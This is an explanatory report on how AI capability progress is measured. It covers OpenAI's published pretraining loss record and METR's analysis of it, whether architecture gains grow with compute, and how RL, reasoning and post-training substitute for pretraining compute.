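The experiment used less than a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's compute, and the result could change in either direction at larger scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think the main benefit of newer designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. The experiment tested only public recipes, so it excludes any methods that leading companies kept secret.

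### OpenAI's loss record

Until November 2026, outsiders had almost no data on the losses of leading companies' models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should adopt loss as a shared safety measure. OpenAI measured loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

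METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

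The slow early period is as surprising as the fast recent one. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from post-training and reasoning. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5.

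A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that methods improved seven times as fast. The record contains no compute figures, and converting loss into compute requires the irreducible loss, E, which nobody knows for this text. OpenAI expects future models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so E must be lower than that. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.18 gives a rough idea of what the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is worth, if it took about three and a half years:

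| Assumed E | Increase in effective compute | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.50 | 13-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 0.60 | 39-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.65 | 119-fold | 3.9-fold |

Effective compute here combines growth in actual compute with gains from better methods. If methods improved threefold a year, they alone would have raised effective compute 47-fold over the period, but the total increase in most rows is smaller than that. On this calculation, OpenAI's pretraining had fallen behind the usual pace by the end of 2025, and much of the drop in 2026 was catching up. However, the exponent comes from dense models trained on ordinary text. If the exponent for code is smaller, every figure in the table would be higher.

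### What could explain the faster fall

A delayed increase in compute would produce this pattern without any sudden change in the pace of research. gw (2026) argues for this explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud by gw's estimate, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. That would have given OpenAI time to fix its pretraining, apply its accumulated research and then use its available compute in one or more larger runs. gw considers this the leading explanation.

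Anthropic's record somewhat supports an explanation specific to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before then, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so the levels and slopes of their curves aren't directly comparable.

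The faster fall at both companies could also mean that research has sped up, perhaps with help from AI. METR estimated in a separate report that AI was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, because the company would also have given its researchers more compute for experiments. In one version of the argument, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone speeds progress up by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. Neither estimate concerns OpenAI's losses. AI assistance would probably build up gradually as the tools improve, so it explains the general speed-up at both companies better than it explains a sharp break at one of them.

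OpenAI's newer training data may simply be closer to the test text. The test consists of code, and developers now train their models on much more code than they did in 2022. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides indirect evidence against this. It measured the losses of the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, so models that predicted code well usually predicted other text well too. But this can't show whether OpenAI's training data came to resemble OpenAI's own code.

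Measurement problems could explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each new token covers 5% more text, an equally good model will have about 5% more loss per token. At GPT-4's level that is 0.045, or two years of decline at the early rate, so the change could have made the early years look flatter than they were. The tokenizer change can't explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small, which makes small differences between models less certain.

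### Why the capability index shows no break

METR found no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index. The best of Epoch AI's scores rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June 2026, about 15 points a year, which is close to the trend since 2024.

Loss and the index measure different stages of training. Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning raised index scores a lot but barely changed loss. In Ivanov's data, index scores at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress was independent of loss. At the Llama slopes, 6.9 points a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3 to 7 each year.

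Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as long written reasoning. Using those tokens better would raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss. If OpenAI mainly improved token use until 2025 and pretraining afterwards, the index could rise steadily while the loss stayed nearly flat and then fell. METR presents this only as a possible explanation.

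### What compute figures would settle

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same plot with training FLOP in place of dates. If the models from before and after February 2026 lay on one smooth curve, more compute would explain the faster fall. If the newer models lay well below the old curve, better methods or more suitable data would have to explain the gap. The size of the gap would give the compute-equivalent gain if the old curve covered a wide enough range of compute to estimate E. OpenAI would also need to publish active parameters and training tokens, because training a model on far more text than is optimal for its compute raises its loss.

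Outsiders couldn't tell from compute figures alone how much of a fall in required compute came from better methods and how much from training data that resembled the test. OpenAI would also have to publish the same models' losses on other kinds of text. To find out how much AI contributed to the better methods, outsiders would need records of how OpenAI's researchers developed them.

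## Does an architecture's advantage stay the same as compute grows?

Most changes to the transformer save about the same fraction of compute at every scale that researchers have tested. The main measured exception is the transformer's own advantage over the LSTM, which seems to have grown with compute. Mixture-of-experts models may be another, because their compute saving rises slowly with scale according to fitted scaling laws. All these results come from training runs far smaller than today's largest.

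### When a gain is constant

Suppose the old design's reducible loss is aC^(−α) and the new design's is bC^(−β). By the definition of the compute-equivalent gain f, the new design reaches the same loss with compute C/f:

aC^(−α) = b(C/f)^(−β).

The right-hand side equals b·C^(−β)·f^β, so f^β = (a/b)·C^(β−α). Taking the β-th root gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the scaling laws of the old and new architectures have the same exponent β, the new architecture's gain is (a/b)^(1/β) at every level of compute, where a and b are the old and new coefficients. This is an offset change. If the exponents differ, the gain varies with compute, which is a slope change. When the new architecture has the smaller exponent, its gain shrinks as compute grows, and the old architecture eventually becomes better.

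Gundlach and colleagues measured a case with unequal exponents. They put the irreducible loss of their text at 1.9 and fitted the rest as 39.7·C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and 86.2·C^(−0.093) for a modern transformer. With these numbers,

f(C) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28,

so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The same fits give the compute each design needs to reach a chosen loss:

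| Target loss | LSTM (FLOP) | Transformer (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 4.3 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 × 10¹⁶ | 29 |
| 3.3 | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 280 |
| 2.8 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 1,700 |

The paper gives 7.9 for the first target, because its exponents are not rounded. The last two rows are far outside the data.

The transformer also has the larger coefficient (86.2 against 39.7), so the two curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would have the lower loss. A design with a better exponent can therefore look worse in a small enough experiment.

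### Testing innovations one at a time

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Older counterpart | Gain |
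|---|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling of values) before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU feed-forward layers | GeLU feed-forward layers | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

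These gains are smaller than those reported in the papers that introduced the components, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. The team built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting the normalization, position encoding, feed-forward layers and schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

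The likely reason is that a model's components suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Reverting one component alone therefore exaggerates its value. How much the product overestimates the combined gain depends on the method, though. When the team compared individual training curves instead of fitted scaling laws, the four changes together were worth 2.7, not far below the predicted 3.55. The whole step, however, was worth 5.9, even further below 21.7.

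Multiplying published gains will therefore probably overestimate the total. Even so, at this small scale, multiplying the measured 7.9 by other papers' estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers gives about 76, far below 22,000.

### Extrapolating to 2023

To see whether scale could explain the rest, the team trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on C4, a collection of web pages. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Years of refinements to the transformer had therefore barely changed its exponent.

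They then extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training text, the Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction, contributes another factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the first two changes account for 88% of the progress.

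On this account, much of the yearly progress that Ho and colleagues measured came from applying a method invented in 2017 to larger models. Developers with little compute gained far less from that method. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total improvement over the period may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that a decade of Moore's law would bring.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, assuming a constant twofold efficiency gain over dense transformers. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to dense transformers.

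### Can the extrapolation be trusted?

The direction of the result is believable, but the 3,360-fold gain is very uncertain because it relies on extrapolating far beyond the data. The largest transformer had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Training that LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND estimate. Even the 29-fold gain requires extending the LSTM's curve by about a factor of ten. To match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need a few times 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than eight orders of magnitude above what the largest LSTM used.

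Small errors in the exponents change the total a lot over such a wide range of compute. When the team kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, so the two estimates are compatible, but their agreement is weak evidence for either. The choice of irreducible loss affected the total much less.

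The LSTM was also simple. It had one layer at every size, while the transformers grew from one layer to 16, and nearly all of its parameters (19.3 of 20.5 million in the largest model) were in the vocabulary table. During training, the LSTM could adjust its weights only for the effects of the last 32 tokens, while the transformer worked with 128. Gundlach and colleagues found that two-layer LSTMs were worse at every size, but they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings may exist. Beck and colleagues studied much larger models, including xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, and found that its exponents were almost equal to the transformer's. The transformer's steeper slope may therefore be an advantage over the LSTMs of 2012 rather than over recurrent models in general.

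Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, thinks scale dependence plausibly explains much of the measured progress. But Ho, writing for Epoch AI, points out that this dependence might itself change with scale, which a study of tiny models couldn't detect.

### A gain without a new architecture

Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper corrected earlier scaling advice, but the correction changed only how developers divided training compute between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate.

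Gundlach and colleagues didn't test this correction by experiment. They took the Chinchilla formula as true and worked out how much compute the older advice wastes. They used the original constants, which were off, so the last column below repeats the calculation with the refitted ones:

| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under the 2020 advice | Gain from correcting it, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
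|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 67 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²² | 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.1 | 18 | 8 |

Near 10¹⁹ FLOP, both rules give roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so an experiment at that scale would have found no difference between them. The newer rule improves results only in larger runs, where the older rule makes models too big for the amount of text they are trained on. This may be why the older rule's error went uncorrected for two years.

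The correction probably contributed less in practice than the table suggests. The refitted constants lower its value at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP from 3.7 to 2.4, and developers followed the 2020 advice only loosely. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The refitted formula implies that a better balance would have reduced the compute it needed by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 5.5 for a model that used the same compute and followed the advice exactly.

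### What does "algorithmic progress" consist of?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that if one old invention can produce years of measured progress, the usual yearly rates are a poor measure of how many new ideas researchers are finding. He says he has no expertise in training language models.

Byrnes thinks that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. The other changes commonly called algorithmic progress are of different kinds:

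- Methods for handling long texts made much longer contexts practical, but Byrnes found no good way to express their value in compute.
- Engineering for particular chips saves time and money, but it has a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.
- Better data includes text by paid experts and text written by larger models.
- Post-training and reasoning gave models new abilities, which Byrnes doesn't count as greater efficiency.

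Engineering improvements are easy to count twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilization might fall from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Engineers who restore it to 60% make training 1.5 times as efficient, but an outsider who already assumed 60% utilization for the new chips should not count that gain again.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs about $73. Byrnes attributes this 600-fold drop to 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning methods, 2.5-fold better engineering and 8-fold better data. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them as plausible values rather than measuring them.

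The limit of ten looks too low for large models. It allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything they left out. Tian and colleagues estimate that a good mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, which would raise the total to about 20. A commenter on the post also listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the study had not tested, including the Muon optimizer, which may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. A co-author replied that these techniques came after 2023, the last year the study covers.

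At small scale, however, the evidence supports Byrnes. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of improvements to model recipes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of four.

### Do other designs change the slope?

The broadest comparison of architectures, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), found that designs improved at different rates as compute grew, and that the best design changed with scale. It covered more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ordinary transformer often had a worse loss than a competitor of the same size, but it improved the most with more compute.

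The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest size, its loss was higher (1.55 against 1.49) even though it used 12% more compute. Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, scaled badly. Its loss fell by 0.07 when its compute tripled, while the transformer's fell by 0.14. ALBERT saves memory by using the same weights in every layer. Its loss improved as it grew, but its score on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 77 to 27.

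Some of these differences may come from the training settings. Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps with a procedure developed for T5, a Google transformer, and that procedure may not have suited the other designs. The largest models also had the least text per parameter, so the slopes don't measure how each design scales when model size and training text are well balanced.

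Most other studies have found almost no difference in exponents. Joel Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that two kinds of recurrent network improved with extra data at the same rate, as did models trained with two different optimizers. In 2022, Yamini Bansal and colleagues found little difference between several designs for machine translation, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid. Merrill and colleagues could not tell the exponents of Olmo's hybrid and transformer apart. These results fit the theory that the exponent depends mainly on the text. However, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs on speech, which supports Gundlach and colleagues' result with different data.

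*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, November 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether an architecture's advantage is changing as compute grows. An ordinary transformer keeps one list of numbers for each token and uses it both to store context for later tokens and to predict the next token. State-prediction separation gives these jobs to separate parts of the model. Kim tested a version in which half the layers build the stored context and the other half read the finished context to predict the next token. Excluding the vocabulary tables, this version uses the same number of parameters and operations as a transformer.

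Kim trained both designs on 20 billion tokens at four sizes. The new design led by 0.074 in loss at 11.5 million parameters, 0.079 at 27 million, 0.064 at 92 million and 0.042 at 327 million. Although the lead in loss shrank between the two largest sizes, the compute-equivalent gain may have stayed constant, because a larger transformer needs more extra compute for each further reduction in loss. If the loss due to limited size falls with Chinchilla's exponent of about 0.35, a transformer would have to be about 1.4 times as large to match the new design at either size, but two sizes are too few to be sure that the gain is constant.

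When trained on the same amount of text, Kim's version did lose its advantage over the original form of state-prediction separation as the models grew. It was better at the two smallest sizes, tied at 92 million parameters and worse by 0.028 at 327 million. But the original form takes nearly twice as much compute per token, and with equal compute Kim's version was better at both sizes tested, 92 and 327 million.

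### What can small experiments show?

Small experiments take so little compute that researchers can run thousands of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie et al.) reports that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million parameters each. It also reports that scaling laws hold even for models this small, but only after very thorough tuning. No scaling law was visible when the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings per model size. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and an accurate fit required 256.

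Tuning matters less for larger models. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore raises the loss of the smallest models most, which can make a loss curve look steeper than it is. Gundlach and colleagues worked at these sizes and tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, but took most other settings from earlier work. If those settings suited one design better than the other, some of the difference in slope could come from tuning.

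Even well-tuned small models can't reliably show which architecture will perform better at scales far larger than those tested. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to separate samples of 128 runs per model size, the curves agreed near the tested scales but diverged beyond them. Reducible loss becomes small at large scale, so comparing two extrapolated curves mostly means comparing two estimates of irreducible loss, which small models can't estimate precisely.

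Lourie and colleagues compared transformers with normalization before each layer and after it. Normalization before the layer gave the lower loss at the sizes they tested, but extrapolation alone could not settle which design would be better at larger scales. If both designs had the same irreducible loss, normalization before the layer stayed ahead at every scale. If each had its own, normalization after the layer eventually reached a lower loss. The team chose normalization before the layer, which is also today's usual practice, because it was ahead at scales near those they tested and was easier to tune.

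Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives data filtering as a possible example of this. One study found that filtering out low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it's better to keep everything.

Since 2024, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, have tried to train a model of GPT-2's size to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach found that their improvements helped a model with 124 million parameters only slightly more than one with 1.5 billion. Some improvements, such as a particular learning rate, work only near one model size. None had an advantage that clearly grew with scale.

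Gundlach also acknowledges a selection effect in the earlier study. It tested innovations that had already proved important in large models, so it was bound to find few whose advantage shrinks with scale. A developer choosing among new designs doesn't yet know which will prove important in large models, and the designs that do best in small tests will include some whose advantage shrinks as compute grows.

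## What happens when the training method changes instead of the architecture?

A new training method can raise capability more than any of the architecture changes above, with hardly any extra pretraining compute. The clearest early case is o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. Epoch AI compares o1 at its highest effort setting with GPT-4o, the ordinary chat model that OpenAI probably built it from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scores 48% and o1 scores 77%. On MATH Level 5, GPT-4o scores 50% and o1 scores 95%.

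Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining, the scores would have barely risen. For ordinary models, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. At those rates, gains of 29 and 45 points would take roughly 260 and 440 times the compute. These multiples are crude, because both trends combine models from many different families and any trend must flatten as scores near 100%. Still, they are far larger than the 2-fold to 7-fold savings from mixture-of-experts designs.

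### Equal loss, different scores

In 2025 nobody outside OpenAI could be sure that o1 and GPT-4o shared a base model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes how outsiders guess which models share a base by comparing their knowledge cutoffs and prices. The loss record OpenAI published in November 2026 supports the guess that o1 and GPT-4o do, because their pretraining losses are almost the same.

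Kaplan set the losses in that record beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology outlet behind 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports these figures from the post:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
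| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Only losses from the same company are comparable.)

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Within the Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute adds 8 to 15 index points, so a 22-point gain would take roughly 30 to 560 times the compute. This conversion assumes that Anthropic's scale matches the public one. The two seem close enough, since Epoch AI gives o1 about 143 and o3 about 147.

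Pretraining still helped. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training, beat GPT-4o by 10 points. But it scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a much lower loss, so ranking the two by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but o3 also writes far more before it answers. The scores in the table therefore reflect both a change in training and the extra compute o3 uses per question, which is not training compute.

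### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Pretraining trains a model to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and learns from whether they succeed. RL works best where a program can check the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests.

In one common version of reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes 16 answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. If four are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs a base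 model that already succeeds some of the time.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest public example, because DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. According to Epoch AI, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 10% when RL began to 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimated that the RL used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. However, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the RL took only about 101,000 chip-hours, which is under 4% of the 2.664 million that pretraining took.

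Chip-hours and FLOP can diverge in reinforcement learning (RL). For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, so RL takes at least 8N per token, compared with 6N in pretraining. But models generate tokens one at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. A FLOP count therefore understates the chip-hours an RL run used relative to pretraining.

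The gains also depend heavily on the subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of capability. For three of them, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, from WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their RL at tasks like these. However, it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The gradual rise in the attainable score in competition mathematics is consistent with developers aiming their RL at that subject.

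In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the mid-to-late 2024 break in the index came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models didn't change pace then, but sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have made the same one-time shift to large-scale RL, only later. The usual explanation for the later break is that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the data on individual companies are too sparse to show which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist is right, the date a developer adopted large-scale RL predicts its scores better than its compute does.

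### Longer reasoning at answer time

After training, a model can also use more compute on each question by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by answering many times and picking one result. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes leading developers shifting from scaling up training to scaling up this answer-time compute.

A model's training compute doesn't include the compute it uses to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10,000 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, ignoring attention. That is 20 times the compute for a 500-token answer. A billion 10,000-token answers would take about a fifth of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for pretraining.

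Repeated attempts can help a lot where a checker can recognise success. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it solves it at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Without a checker to identify the correct answer, the usual substitute is to take the most common one. When DeepSeek did this with 64 answers from R1-Zero, the AIME score rose from 71% to about 87%. The weights didn't change, so the whole gain came from answer-time compute.

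In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning length. They made a model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and its score on the same competition rose from 50% to 57%.

The effect of RL is harder to isolate because RL also teaches models to write longer answers. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though nobody had asked for longer ones. In 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to separate the effect of RL from that of longer answers by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on, the same model with it off, and the previous Sonnet. He attributes most of the improvement to the longer reasoning. This division is somewhat artificial, since a model without the RL would have used the extra tokens much less effectively.

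Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with RL to their base models, varying the number of attempts per problem. The RL models did much better with one attempt, but with hundreds the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. These results suggest that RL mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Pachocki takes a similar view of the field as a whole, describing most other methods as "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from pretraining. However, Yue and colleagues studied RL runs that were small by the standards of leading companies, and longer runs may well add abilities that the base model lacks.

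### Estimates across many post-training methods

Reasoning models were not the first sign that capability can move without pretraining compute. Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues made the first systematic estimates in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They reviewed techniques of five kinds:

- teaching a model to use tools, such as a web browser
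- better prompts, including requests to reason step by step
- scaffolding, meaning programs that call the model repeatedly and organise its work
- generating several solutions and selecting one
- producing better data for fine-tuning

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" relies on published results rather than new experiments. For each technique, it compares a model's scores with and without the technique, then looks for a larger model that reached the improved score unaided. If the larger model took ten times the training compute, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 10. Most of the techniques improved scores by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

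Researchers publish techniques that work and demonstrate them on the tasks where they work best, so these gains are probably larger than a typical user would see. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, for much the same reason that the transformer's separate improvements couldn't be. Several of the techniques use extra compute at answer time, so comparing them with an unaided larger model is less fair than it looks.

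Tools have become more important since then. Epoch AI notes that o3 with tools scores well above o3 without them, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, makes the underlying model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other programs. Two benchmark scores for the same trained model can therefore differ by as much as the scores of two models trained with very different amounts of compute.

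### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

For years, each new GPT took about 100 times the training compute of the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got a better model with less compute by focusing on post-training.

Until September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made it productive to spend more on post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, developers could match its performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, which reduces the total from $202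 million to $22 million.

This 10-fold figure is far below the multiples of several hundred that o1's scores imply. Epoch AI warns that the 10-fold figure rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 are also tests where long reasoning helps most. The saving should be much smaller on a wider set of tasks, many of which need only knowledge.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5, and the result would presumably have been even stronger. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL on a larger model takes longer and needs more experiments, good training problems take time to build, and rivals were pressing OpenAI to release something. GPT-5's compute saving applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably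 took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

Post-training could grow for only a short time before it added substantially to total compute. If post-training compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, as Epoch AI estimates it did, the two are equal after eight months. After that, each tripling of post-training compute greatly increases the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has published no compute figures to confirm this, but the steep fall in its pretraining loss during 2026 shows that it returned to improving pretraining.

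### Does reinforcement learning have a scaling curve?

RL compute would be a useful predictor in its own right if small runs forecast large ones, as they do in pretraining. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues tested this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), with experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems a model solved as RL went on, and fitted

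R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

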